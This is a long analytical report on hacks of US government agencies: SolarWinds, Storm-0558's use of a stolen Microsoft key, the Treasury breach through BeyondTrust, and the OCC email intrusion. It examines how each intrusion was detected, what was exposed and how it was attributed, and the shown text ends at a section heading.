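FedScoop reported that the intruders reached the email accounts of high-ranking officials at Commerce. The Department of Justice learned on December 24, 2020 that they had also accessed its Microsoft email. Reuters named Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, as another victim, according to Bloomberg Government's *U.S. Agencies Exposed in Attack by Suspected Russian Hackers* (2020).

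FedScoop wrote that hackers had accessed networks at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The department's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) said the malware was on business networks only and had not affected essential national security functions. Both accounts can be true, since a weapons agency also has business networks. The department's statement is less reassuring for companies than for the military, because an agency would normally keep its contracts and its correspondence with firms on business networks.

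Neuberger said the intruders had probably compromised any file or email on a network they entered. Wales thought that in many cases they mainly wanted sensitive but unclassified communications. Most company secrets in government hands are also sensitive but unclassified, but the agencies' public accounts don't show which companies' information the intruders read.

Some of the nine agencies compromised through SolarWinds seem not to have declared a major incident. The White House's *FISMA FY 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2022) lists seven major incidents across the government that year, only "several" of them related to SolarWinds. Unless one report covered more than one agency, at least two of the nine did not judge the theft serious enough to require notifying Congress.

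In February 2021, Neuberger said only that the intruder was "likely of Russian origin". On April 15, the US government formally named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as responsible. Russia has denied involvement.

### Why the government's sensors missed it

FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, found the campaign in December 2020. CyberScoop reported that at a Senate hearing the following March, Rob Portman, the committee's senior Republican, asked why a private company had detected it before the government did. The government had spent $6 billion on EINSTEIN by then, according to Route Fifty's *Senators ask if Einstein, CDM can combat advanced attacks* (2021).

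EINSTEIN missed the attack partly for the same reason as at OPM. Nobody had yet identified the malware, so EINSTEIN had no signature for it. The intruders also made their traffic hard to tell from ordinary business traffic by using rented servers, often in the victim's own country, changing addresses frequently, and building unpredictable delays into the backdoor's communications. In a June 2021 letter to Wyden, CISA (2021) wrote that EINSTEIN's intrusion detection had lost much of its value as more traffic was encrypted. US intelligence agencies didn't see the attack either. Neuberger explained that the intruders had launched it from inside the United States, where those agencies largely can't see into private networks.

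CISA's defence was that everyone else had missed the attack too, including companies and agencies with commercial tools that look for unusual behaviour instead of known signatures. Wales told senators that FireEye had not used an intrusion detection system and could not have found the attack with one. This is a fair defence of EINSTEIN's engineering, but it also means that a very expensive program could do little against the most capable intruders until one of their victims caught them.

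EINSTEIN did help afterwards. Once investigators knew which addresses to look for, CISA searched EINSTEIN's traffic records for agencies that had contacted them. On December 13 CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion versions, and every agency that had reported using one did so within 72 hours. That was much faster than anything OPM managed, and it shows that a central authority can get agencies to act quickly when the instruction is simple.

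In reply to Wyden's questions, CISA also agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralized the malware. It had seen victims with this setup, where the backdoor tried to connect out and failed, and nothing further happened. Agencies could have set up such a firewall themselves. Both the NSA and NIST, the government's standards institute, advised administrators to block all unnecessary network traffic, and SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion did not need to contact unknown servers on the internet.

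CISA warned that such a rule would not stop every kind of intrusion and might not suit every agency. It also said that ordering particular settings across the government would be impractical, although the law lets it issue binding directives. CISA may be right about firewalls in general, but a rule for servers as privileged as Orion's would have been much narrower. CISA also didn't know how many agencies, or which ones, had followed its longstanding advice to divide their networks into segments.

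### Executive Order 14028 and zero trust

In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (March 2021), an unnamed official said that a review of SolarWinds had found "significant gaps" in the technology of federal cybersecurity. The official complained mainly of poor visibility, saying "we cannot defend a network if we can't see a network." The official also complained that software buyers had no easy way to judge a product's security, and compared this with New York's restaurants, which had to post their hygiene grades in the window.

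President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 two months later. It required agencies to adopt multi-factor login and encryption within 180 days, to keep better logs, and to install software that monitors individual computers for signs of an intruder. Companies that sell software to the government would have to meet secure development standards, and contractors would have to share more information about breaches. The login requirement was a third attempt at much the same goal, after the 2011 deadline and the 2015 sprint.

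The order also required agencies to plan a move to "zero trust". In an older network, a computer already inside the agency's network can reach many other machines with few further checks. Under zero trust, each time a person or program requests a file, even from inside the network, the system checks who is asking, from what device, and whether that account needs the file for its work. In January 2022 the budget office gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet its first set of zero trust goals.

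If agencies had used zero trust in 2020, the intruders would have found it harder to get from an Orion server to the login system. But zero trust makes the login system more important, because every check relies on it to confirm who someone is. An intruder who can forge that confirmation passes the identity checks. Checks on the device and unusual behaviour might still catch the intruder, so logging is as much a part of the approach as login.

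*Senate Report 117-274* describes a bill, backed by a Senate committee, that would have written zero trust and stronger logging into FISMA. Congress did not pass it, and the executive order's requirements remained executive policy, which a later president can change without a vote.

A reporter on the March 2021 call asked whether agencies should replace commercial platforms with their own systems. The official said no, because the best commercial technology, including cloud security, was stronger. There was good evidence for this view, since hackers that month were exploiting four flaws in the version of Microsoft's Exchange email software that customers run on their own servers. But moving email to the cloud also meant relying on Microsoft to protect the keys.

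### One key for every mailbox

In May 2023, hackers began reading messages in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which calls the hackers Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for them, and describes the group as associated with the Chinese government. Homeland Security had set up the Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, in February 2022 under Executive Order 14028, according to the Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024).

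As in 2020, the hackers forged login tokens, but this time the key that signed the tokens belonged to Microsoft. The company had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and stopped replacing them after the process caused a major cloud outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

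The stolen key was meant for consumer accounts, but it also opened government mailboxes because of a flaw in Microsoft's code for checking tokens. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one shared list, but it hadn't properly updated the code to tell them apart. With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could get into essentially any Exchange Online account.

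The group used this access sparingly. It read the mail of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China; and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia. The Board thought the group had concentrated on valuable and urgent targets, and Microsoft thought the group had also weighed the risk of getting caught.

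The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several of the accounts belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June. The loss is harder to measure at the Commerce Department, which holds exporters' licence applications, including those for advanced chips bound for China. The Board said some of the officials' mailboxes probably contained information about US economic policy toward China, but it did not report a theft of licensing files.

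### How State caught it

The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail system on June 15, 2023. The next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The staff had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mail and how, so the rule could flag an application that behaved differently.

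The alerts could have been innocent, and the same rule had produced false alarms before, but State rated them a moderate-level event, investigated, and contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday. By Monday it had confirmed that an intruder had read six accounts. State later told the FBI that the access had started on June 13. If so, State noticed the intruder within two days, while OPM took 343 days to notice its second intruder.

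The log was available only with a premium licence, which State had bought and few if any other victims had. State also succeeded because its rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. The Board heard that few organizations analysed this log in detail, and that smaller ones would have found it difficult.

Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into devices, and didn't work out until June 26 that they were signing their own tokens with a Microsoft key. Between June 21 and 24, the hackers got into six more State accounts. An agency can't evict an intruder who holds its supplier's key, even if it detects the intrusion quickly. Microsoft disabled the key in late June, and the hackers almost immediately tried phishing the same mailboxes, which suggests they had lost their access.

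Commerce learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23. Microsoft first dated the theft there to June 21, but later logs put the first access at June 6, so the hackers had been reading the department's mail for 17 days by then. Commerce did not have the premium licence that came with better logging. Microsoft turned that logging on after the discovery but could not supply the missing records for the earlier period. It shared parts of other logs, but they were too incomplete for Commerce to make a full assessment.

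The 2023 intrusion was the second time in three years that hackers had read email at Commerce. CISA had warned publicly in January 2021 that cheaper licences did not log all access to mailboxes, but Commerce was still using one 29 months later. The department could have bought the better licence, as State did. The Board put more of the blame on the pricing and said that cloud companies should stop charging extra for security logs. Both criticisms seem fair, because customers should not have to pay more to find out whether someone has broken into a supplier's product, and Commerce had more reason than most to buy the logs after the earlier breach.

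The hackers also got into some officials' personal accounts, which agencies can't monitor. Microsoft was at first legally unable to tell agencies which of their employees were affected, and some victims mistook its warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon was suspicious of the email asking him to change his password, so he changed it without using the link. He learned only later, from the FBI, that hackers had been in his account.

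### What an agency could have prevented

The two campaigns look alike because both involved a trusted supplier and forged tokens, but they left agencies with very different amounts of control.

| Stage | What an agency could do | What only the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in Orion (2020) | Very little, since the signature was genuine | Protect the process that builds its software |
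| Backdoor contacts the hackers (2020) | Block outgoing connections from Orion servers | Very little, once customers had installed the update |
| Forged tokens (2020) | Guard its own signing certificate and look for tokens with no matching login | Make login records detailed enough to check |
| Theft and use of Microsoft's key (2023) | Nothing | Isolate keys, replace them often, reject consumer keys for work accounts |
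| Reading of email (2023) | Buy the better logs and write alerts | Include those logs in every licence |

The agencies could not have kept the malicious code out in 2020, but they could have made it useless by following public firewall advice, which worked for the victims that had followed it. They can be faulted only so far, though, because the same intruders had other ways in and would probably have tried them.

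The 2023 break-in itself was outside the agencies' control. The Board concluded that it "should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Its best evidence was that competitors already had protections Microsoft lacked. Google relied as far as possible on tokens that it recorded in a database when it issued them, so its systems could detect a token it had never issued. Amazon gave each user separate keys and signed each request for one specific action. Google had rebuilt its defences after a 2009 break-in that the Board linked to the same group that later hacked Microsoft.

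Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key when the Board finished its report. In September 2023 it had published a post saying that the hackers had probably used an engineer's account to take the key from a file saved after a system crash. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. For six months, agencies deciding how far to trust Microsoft's cloud had wrong information about whether the company had fixed the problem.

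Agencies have more power over a supplier when they act together. The Board recommended that CISA check every year which protections the main cloud companies use and publish the results, even if a company refused to answer. It also wanted the program that approves cloud services for federal use to be able to re-examine a service after a serious breach. These measures would give the government some of the visibility that the official on the 2021 call had wanted, at the companies that now hold much of its email.

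In January 2025 Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, so the Board could no longer press for these changes. At the time, the members were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Three weeks earlier, the Treasury had disclosed that hackers had entered its systems with a key stolen from another supplier, BeyondTrust.

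## The Treasury intrusion of December 2024

On December 30, 2024, the Treasury told Congress that hackers had got into staff computers through BeyondTrust, which sells software for remote technical support. The department had already lost email to Russian intelligence in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020. This time the intruders seemed most interested in sanctions and international affairs, and according to press reports they also reached material from CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment. If so, this case is closer to a theft of company secrets than the earlier intrusions were.

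### How one key opened many computers

BeyondTrust's Remote Support product lets a technician see an employee's screen and operate the computer from somewhere else, so the computer has to accept instructions sent through the service. The Treasury used the cloud version, which BeyondTrust operates, to support staff in its Departmental Offices.

The hackers stole an API key, a password that one program sends to another to show that it may give instructions. Because the key is meant for software, using it doesn't require a smart card. Aditi Hardikar, the Treasury's assistant secretary for management, wrote to Congress that the hackers had used the key to "override the service's security" and reach employees' workstations, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Accessed US Treasury Workstations in ‘Major’ Cybersecurity Incident*.

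*BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), an advisory from WA SOC, a Western Australian government security centre, adds that the hackers used the key to reset local application passwords. A local account exists only inside the support product, which checks the password without using the customer's login system. Anyone who resets a technician's local password can therefore sign in as that technician. The hackers probably then opened support sessions on Treasury machines, which would have treated them as the help desk. This bypassed the Treasury's own controls on employee logins.

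Such controls work against the attacks they were designed for. The Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of ten other people describes phishing emails, with links to fake login pages, that one defendant sent in May 2018 to about 63 accounts at the Commerce Department and its International Trade Administration. The attempt failed, partly because the trade agency used multi-factor login. Multi-factor login would not have helped against the BeyondTrust key, because the hackers didn't need an employee's password.

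An agency can reduce the risk by making employees approve each support session. The Treasury has not said whether it required this. According to CPO Magazine, the hackers worked outside normal business hours, when few employees would have been at their desks to approve a session. This suggests that the service could connect to unattended machines.

### Three months unnoticed

The FBI estimates that the intrusion lasted from about September 2 to December 6, 2024. The estimate comes from an agent's sworn affidavit, which the Department of Justice (2025) published the following March.

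BeyondTrust first detected odd activity on December 2, in one customer's copy of the service. On December 5 it determined that the attack had affected several customers, so it suspended their copies and revoked the key, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The final count was 17 customers. The FBI dates the change of key to December 6, not December 5, but by either date the intruders had been inside for about three months.

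BeyondTrust said it had notified "known impacted customers" on December 5, according to CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*. The Treasury did not hear until December 8, so BeyondTrust may not have known on the 5th that the Treasury was a victim. The three-day gap probably delayed the department's investigation without exposing more files, since the stolen key no longer worked.

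During its own investigation, BeyondTrust found two flaws in its software. The more serious one, CVE-2024-12356, allowed an attacker to run commands on the system without logging in. The company patched all its cloud customers' copies on December 16 and released a fix for customers who run the product on their own servers, according to TechTarget's *BeyondTrust SaaS instances breached in cyber attack*. BeyondTrust disclosed the second flaw two days later.

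TechTarget's *Treasury Department hacked* calls it likely that the hackers used these flaws to steal the key. But in January 2025 SecurityWeek's *China Targeted Foreign Investment, Sanctions Offices in Treasury Hack* noted that BeyondTrust had not specifically confirmed that the hackers used the serious flaw against the Treasury. CISA listed that flaw as one that attackers were exploiting, but the listing doesn't establish who exploited it or when. If the hackers did get in through this flaw, they had a working method for more than three months before a patch existed, and the Treasury could not have fixed it on its own.

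The Treasury could have noticed the results, though. A support session at night that no employee has requested is unusual, and the hackers reached hundreds of machines. Automatically comparing sessions with help-desk requests would have had a fair chance of catching them, much as a detection rule the State Department had written itself caught the Exchange hackers in 2023. This assumes BeyondTrust gave the Treasury usable session records, which neither has confirmed.

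GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach*, an article on a small security news site, reported that the attack did not affect the copies of its software that BeyondTrust runs under FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. If that is right, the Treasury was using a version outside the program to support its most senior officials.

Hardikar wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee 22 days after BeyondTrust's warning. She wrote that the Treasury had called in CISA immediately, and the department classed the intrusion as a major incident. The letter did not give the number of workstations or describe the documents.

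### What the hackers reached

Most public information about the losses comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed an internal Treasury report in January 2025. The hackers got into more than 400 laptops and desktops and more than 3,000 files, and obtained employees' usernames and passwords, according to a Bloomberg story that CPA Practice Advisor republished as *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (2025). The hackers did not get into the department's email or classified systems.

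The figure for Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen is less well supported because it comes from one unnamed person, who told Bloomberg that the hackers had accessed fewer than 50 files on her computer (Bloomberg Law, *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in US Treasury Breach*, 2025). The hackers also got into the computers of her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, and of Brad Smith, the acting under secretary. Both men later announced sanctions over Chinese hacking.

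| What the hackers reached | Extent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations in the Departmental Offices | "Certain" machines | Official: letter to Congress |
| Documents on those workstations | "Certain unclassified documents" | Official: letter to Congress |
| Laptops and desktops | More than 400 | Press, from the internal report |
| Files | More than 3,000 | Press, from the internal report |
| Files on Yellen's computer | Fewer than 50 | Press, from one unnamed person |
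| Sanctions office | Targeted | Press, including two officials who spoke to CNN |
| Office of Financial Research and the Secretary's office | Targeted | Press: Washington Post |
| CFIUS | Related systems and investigation material | Press, from three unnamed officials and the internal report |

The internal report is better evidence than an anonymous remark, because Treasury staff wrote it while investigating. But the public has only journalists' descriptions of it.

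The two large figures work out to an average of seven or eight files per machine, which is very few for an office computer. The hackers may have picked out what they wanted, or the Treasury may have counted only files that left a record when opened, in which case 3,000 is a minimum.

The files included travel data, organization charts and sanctions material, according to Engadget's *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's*. Though not very secret, an organization chart would help a hacker write a convincing email to the right official. The intruders also reached "law enforcement sensitive" information, including material on CFIUS investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers infiltrated US Treasury Secretary's PC*.

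Hardikar said the users kept the documents on their workstations, so the hackers could read them without breaking into a central database or the email system.

### What companies tell CFIUS

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, though some deals involving sensitive technology require one. Companies file voluntarily because the government can force them to undo a deal that CFIUS never cleared, and they disclose extensive information to get that clearance.

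Under the committee's regulations, a full notice describes the deal and its value. The US company lists its products, market share, competitors and contracts with federal agencies, identifies any export-controlled technology, and supplies its cybersecurity plan if it has one. The foreign buyer discloses its ownership up to the ultimate parent, any foreign government's stake, and its plans for the business, such as closing a factory or moving research abroad. It must also provide passport details and other personal information for its directors and senior officers. The law exempts all this from public release.

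CFIUS staff then add their own questions, notes and draft conditions. The intelligence agencies' assessment of the buyer is normally classified, so the hackers should not have been able to reach it. But officials negotiate with the companies' lawyers on unclassified systems.

A Chinese buyer already knows what is in its own filing, so the Chinese government would learn most from the American side of the file. Notes on how reviewers traced an investment fund to a state-owned parent would help the next buyer hide the connection. CFIUS also looks into deals that nobody has reported to it, and Beijing could learn from a list of those which purchases had drawn attention and which had not. Filings from other countries' buyers could also be valuable. If a Japanese company applies to buy an American chip designer, Chinese competitors would like to read the designer's description of its technology.

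The sanctions files are valuable for a shorter time. When the Treasury sanctions a company, it blocks the company's property in the United States at once, so a target that learns of the plan a week ahead can move its money. Once the sanctions take effect, the warning no longer helps the target, although the file may still show how investigators built their case.

No company is publicly known to have lost its CFIUS filing in this intrusion. "Investigation material" could mean a complete notice with its attachments, or just an official's list of meetings. The Treasury's letter refers only to access, so it is unclear how much the hackers copied. In March 2025, Justice Department and FBI officials declined to give reporters more details because the investigation was continuing.

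CNN's sources worried less about any single document than about what China could learn by combining many unclassified ones. This concern is reasonable but impossible to measure from outside.

### Who has been charged, and with what

The Treasury's letter had blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state without naming anyone. On January 17, 2025, the department sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker, for his part in the intrusion. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon and Hacker Associated with Treasury* (2025) described him as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The department also sanctioned a company, Sichuan Juxinhe, that day over a separate campaign against American telephone networks.

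On March 5 the Justice Department unsealed three indictments charging a total of 12 people, and many journalists linked all 12 to the Treasury intrusion. CyberScoop's *US indicts 12 Chinese nationals for vast espionage attack spree* described the Treasury attack as part of the campaign for which prosecutors had charged them. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) listed the Treasury among the targets in the case against Yin and a second man, Zhou Shuai. TechTarget wrote that the indictments covered the intrusion.

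The charging papers don't support this. The two indictments of Yin date from 2018 and 2023, before the Treasury intrusion. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* from 2023, which also names Zhou, covers June 2018 to November 2020, and the Treasury is not among its seven American victims. The third indictment concerns i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, and covers events only up to 2023.

| Document | Person or company | What it covers | Tied to the Treasury intrusion? |
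|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 indictment | Yin | Intrusions from 2013 to 2015 | No |
| 2023 indictment | Yin and Zhou | June 2018 to November 2020 | No |
| December 2024 indictment | Eight i-Soon staff and two police officials | 2016 to 2023 | No |
| January 2025 sanctions | Yin | Treasury intrusion | Yes |
| January 2025 sanctions | Sichuan Juxinhe | Telephone networks | No |
| March 2025 affidavit | Yin | Treasury intrusion and other hacking | Yes |
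| March 2025 affidavit | Zhou | A separate server account | No |
| March 2025 sanctions | Zhou and his company | Sale of stolen data | No |

The confusion is understandable because the Justice Department unsealed the indictments along with a warrant to seize servers and web addresses, and the affidavit supporting that warrant contains the FBI's evidence about the Treasury.

The Treasury had given the FBI the internet addresses that the hackers used. These belonged to rented virtual servers, and the hosting company's records showed that some of the servers had been leased through an account opened on September 29, 2024. Payments for that account and two older ones came from the same source, which the FBI traced to an account in Yin's name, with an email address and phone number that it had confirmed were his. The last login to one of the older accounts on September 29 also came from the internet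 address used to open the new account that day.

This is good evidence of who paid for the servers but weaker evidence of who used them. Officials said that Yin and his co-conspirators had set up the account, according to The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*, so more than one person may have used it. The account was also opened about four weeks after the intrusion began, so it can't have supplied the first servers. To get the warrant, the FBI had to show a magistrate judge only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof of guilt. The attribution is official and unusually well documented, but the indictments add nothing to it. A trial is unlikely because Yin and Zhou live in China. The State Department has offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of either man.

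China denied responsibility as soon as the breach became public. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning dismissed "groundless accusations that lack evidence" and said China opposes all hacking, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024). Her complaint about evidence was fair at the time, since the Treasury had offered none in its letter. It became less convincing in March, when the FBI set out the payment records in its affidavit.

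### A market for stolen files

Unlike a typical government spy, Yin hacked for profit. The FBI traced this work back to at least 2013, when he wrote to an associate about satisfying his "boss" with a successful intrusion. He had worked for Zhou's company, Shanghai Heiying. In 2020 Zhou seemed to be working from a list of wanted information that almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker Involved in the Compromise of Sensitive U.S. Victim*. Items on the list included data on public servants and border crossings.

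Prosecutors allege that Zhou sold some of Yin's stolen data through i-Soon, which charged Chinese ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into. But only some of the buyers of data stolen by Yin and his associates had links to the Chinese government or military. A competitor might pay for files about a company even if no intelligence service had asked for them. Nobody has shown that Yin sold any Treasury files.

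The 2023 indictment also shows that law firms, like regulators, are useful targets for hackers seeking deal documents. One victim was an American firm that specialized in business transactions and intellectual property. In December 2019 the hackers tried to copy an archive of its employees' email. A company negotiating with CFIUS usually has lawyers who keep their own copies of the notice, so even perfect security at the Treasury would not have been enough to protect it.

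### Repairs, and a new flaw in 2026

In her letter, Hardikar mentioned only one repair, taking the BeyondTrust service offline, and said there was no evidence that the hackers still had access. A department spokesperson said that the Treasury had "significantly bolstered its cyber defense" over the previous four years, a period that included the intrusion. The department did not explain how it would supervise its next support supplier.

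BeyondTrust replaced the key, moved affected customers to new copies of the service and fixed the two flaws. In February 2026, attackers began exploiting another critical flaw, CVE-2026-1731, in the same Remote Support product and a related one. It also let attackers run commands without logging in. Security experts considered it a variant of a previously exploited flaw, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Urges Immediate BeyondTrust Update to Patch RCE Vulnerability Following Active Exploitation*.

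An outside team that included the researcher Harsh Jaiswal found the flaw and reported it to the company. The team warned that it was easy to exploit and that about 8,500 self-hosted copies on the internet might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability in remote access tools (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026). On February 10 Rapid7, a security company, published a full technical analysis. The first public demonstration of an exploit appeared the same day, and attacks began within 24 hours, according to SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks*. On February 13 CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the flaw. That deadline was short by government standards, but an agency that waited for it would have been exposed to known attacks for about five days.

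Some of the attackers were ransomware gangs, which lock or steal data for money. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 16,400 exposed copies of the product and listed healthcare and higher education among the affected sectors. The attacks show that fixing the 2024 flaws had not made the product safe, but they aren't evidence of another state-backed theft from an agency.

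The two episodes affected different customers. In 2024 the stolen key worked only against the cloud service, so agencies that ran the software on their own servers were not affected. In 2026 BeyondTrust had patched its cloud customers by February 2, more than a week before the attacks, while customers with their own servers had to install the fix themselves. An agency choosing between cloud and self-hosted software must decide whether it trusts the supplier's key management more than its own speed at patching. Either way, it gives outside software control over the computers where its staff read companies' files, so it needs its own way to detect misuse of that control.

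## The bank regulator whose email was read, 2023 to 2025

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is a bureau of the Treasury that supervises about 1,000 banks, from small community lenders to JPMorgan Chase. These banks hold $16.7 trillion, or 67 percent of all US bank assets, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). In February 2025, two months after the Treasury learned of the BeyondTrust intrusion, the OCC discovered that someone had been reading its staff's email for most of two years.

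The OCC has confirmed that an intruder accessed confidential information that banks had given the agency. This is the closest known case to a regulator losing the secrets of the firms it supervises. OPM lost files about people, and it is unclear whether the hackers who breached the Treasury got any company's full filing. But nobody has officially named the OCC intruder, who may not have worked for a state.

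### One account, a hundred mailboxes

The intruder used one of the agency's service accounts. Some office software has to open employees' mailboxes, for example to archive messages or search them for a lawsuit, so administrators give it an account that can read many mailboxes. Anyone with that account's credentials can download an employee's messages from Microsoft's servers without the employee's password or smart card, and the employee sees nothing unusual. Russian intelligence had copied email through service accounts in the SolarWinds campaign, so the risk was public knowledge by early 2021.

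The OCC (2025) disclosed in a letter to bank chief executives on April 14, 2025, that the account had administrator-level privileges in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Rodney Hood, the acting comptroller, did not say in the letter what the account was for or how the intruder got its credentials.

The OCC hired two security companies, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, to investigate. Mandiant found that the account existed only in the cloud and saw no evidence that the intruder had compromised others there. Neither company found any sign that the intruder had moved into the OCC's other systems. That is reassuring, but the intruder had little reason to go further, because one set of credentials was enough to reach the email. At OPM, hackers had to move from machine to machine to reach the valuable files, and each step gave defenders a chance to notice them.

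### Why nobody noticed for 21 months

The intruder had access from May 2023, according to a draft letter to Congress described in Bloomberg's *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). An earlier version of the story, published in Claims Journal, gave the date as June 2023, citing one unnamed person. By either date, the intruder went unnoticed for about as long as OPM's first hacker.

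The OCC had email logs going back to 2022, and by mid-April 2025 it had identified the compromised mailboxes, the dates, and the messages and attachments that the intruder had accessed. OPM in 2014 and the Commerce Department in 2023 had lacked the logs to reconstruct what their intruders had read. The OCC's logs had presumably been accumulating evidence of the intrusion from the start, but no alert had drawn anyone's attention to it.

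The State Department detected the Exchange hackers through mailbox alerts in June 2023, within weeks of the start of the OCC intrusion. The OCC is a much smaller agency, so the comparison is a little unfair, but a fairly simple rule might have caught its intruder too. On February 11, 2025, a threat-hunting team at Microsoft told the OCC that the service account was interacting oddly with staff mailboxes. The account's logins came from a location linked to a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's real internet address. Office software normally connects from the same few servers, so the OCC could have set an alert for logins to this account from anywhere else. That would have worked early on only if the intruder had used the VPN from the beginning, which the OCC has not disclosed. Microsoft deserves credit for the warning, although it had missed the activity in its own cloud for 21 months.

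In March 2024, about ten months after the intruder got in, an outside security company found no sign of advanced hackers in the OCC's "on-premise" network, meaning the machines the agency runs itself. The OCC (2025) described this as "important assurance" in its July 2025 cybersecurity report. The finding may well have been correct, but it did not cover the agency's email, which was in Microsoft's cloud.

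The annual audit gave no warning either. The Treasury's inspector general rated the OCC's security program Level 4, the second highest of five levels, for fiscal 2024, while the intruder was reading email throughout that year. The OCC got the same rating for fiscal 2025, when it discovered the intrusion. These audits mostly measure whether an agency has sound security processes and follows them, which is useful but doesn't show whether someone has broken in. OPM had bad audits before its breach and the OCC had good ones, so a high score is weak evidence that a regulator can keep a secret.

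A contractor managed the OCC's email system, and Hood wrote that the agency had since "enhanced oversight" of that work. He also blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" when the OCC notified Congress, and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings that led to the unauthorized access." That wording suggests that someone inside the agency had flagged a relevant weakness, but Hood did not describe the findings.

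### What the OCC told the public

On February 26, two weeks after shutting the intruder out, the OCC (2025) announced that it had "identified, isolated and resolved" a security incident. It said it had found "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no indication of any impact on the financial sector "at this time".

In April, Murphy and Bleiberg reported that the intruder had accessed about 103 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails. The accounts belonged to senior deputy comptrollers, supervisors of international banking and other staff. The OCC's announcements gave no totals, so these figures come from unnamed people and the draft letter to Congress.

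The 103 accounts were arguably a limited number, since the OCC employed about 2,355 examiners in September 2024. Readers also needed to know whose accounts they were, because a senior deputy comptroller's mailbox is far more useful to a spy than a junior examiner's.

The statement about the financial sector is harder to defend. By February 26 the OCC had been analysing the compromised messages for two weeks, and it knew what bank supervisors write to each other about. The OCC may have meant only that no bank's operations had suffered, but many readers would have taken the statement to mean that the banks had nothing to worry about. The OCC could have said instead that it did not yet know which banks' information the intruder had read.

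By April 7 the OCC had read enough of the emails to classify the incident as major. In the draft letter, Kristen Baldwin, the agency's chief information officer, said this was because the incident was likely to cause "demonstrable harm to public confidence", one of the grounds in the White House definition of a major incident.

The reported totals work out to about 70 emails per account per month, or three or four per working day. Senior officials receive many more, so the intruder may have searched for particular messages or read some mailboxes for only part of the period. The OCC's public statements mention access but not copying. However, when a program outside the agency opens a message, Microsoft's server sends it the contents, so the intruder could have kept everything they read.

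### What supervisory information contains

The OCC examines every bank at least once every 12 to 18 months. In each cycle, examiners assess the bank's technology and cybersecurity and rate its management of IT risks. If they find a serious enough problem, they send the board a "matter requiring attention", which describes what the bank has to fix. The OCC therefore has a written record of where each bank's defences are weak. It also examines companies that process payments or run other services for many banks, so a single report might describe a flaw that affects all of a supplier's customers.

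Banks also give the regulator sensitive documents. In a June 2025 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the trade association SIFMA (2025) and three other financial industry groups said these include acquisition plans, plans for replacing senior executives, previews of earnings, and the results of penetration tests, in which a bank pays experts to try to break into its systems.

A thief could use these documents in several ways:

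- A penetration test tells a hacker which attacks have already worked. Finextra reported that banks feared targeted attacks or extortion based on the stolen emails.
- Someone who reads an earnings preview or an acquisition plan can trade on it before the market finds out.
- An examiner's opinion that a bank is weak can be dangerous by itself. If it leaks, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and a bank that might have recovered can fail. A hostile government could hold on to such an opinion and release it during a crisis.
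- The OCC also supervises 49 US branches and agencies of foreign banks. Their home governments might like to know what American supervisors think of them.

Much of this information loses its value within months, as banks publish their earnings and repair the flaws found in penetration tests. But the intruder had access for so long that they could have read most of it while it was still useful.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the emails in these ways. In April 2025 the OCC and a contractor were still checking whether the emails contained information about banks' customers, and whether any information from them had appeared on the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data.

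### No named culprit

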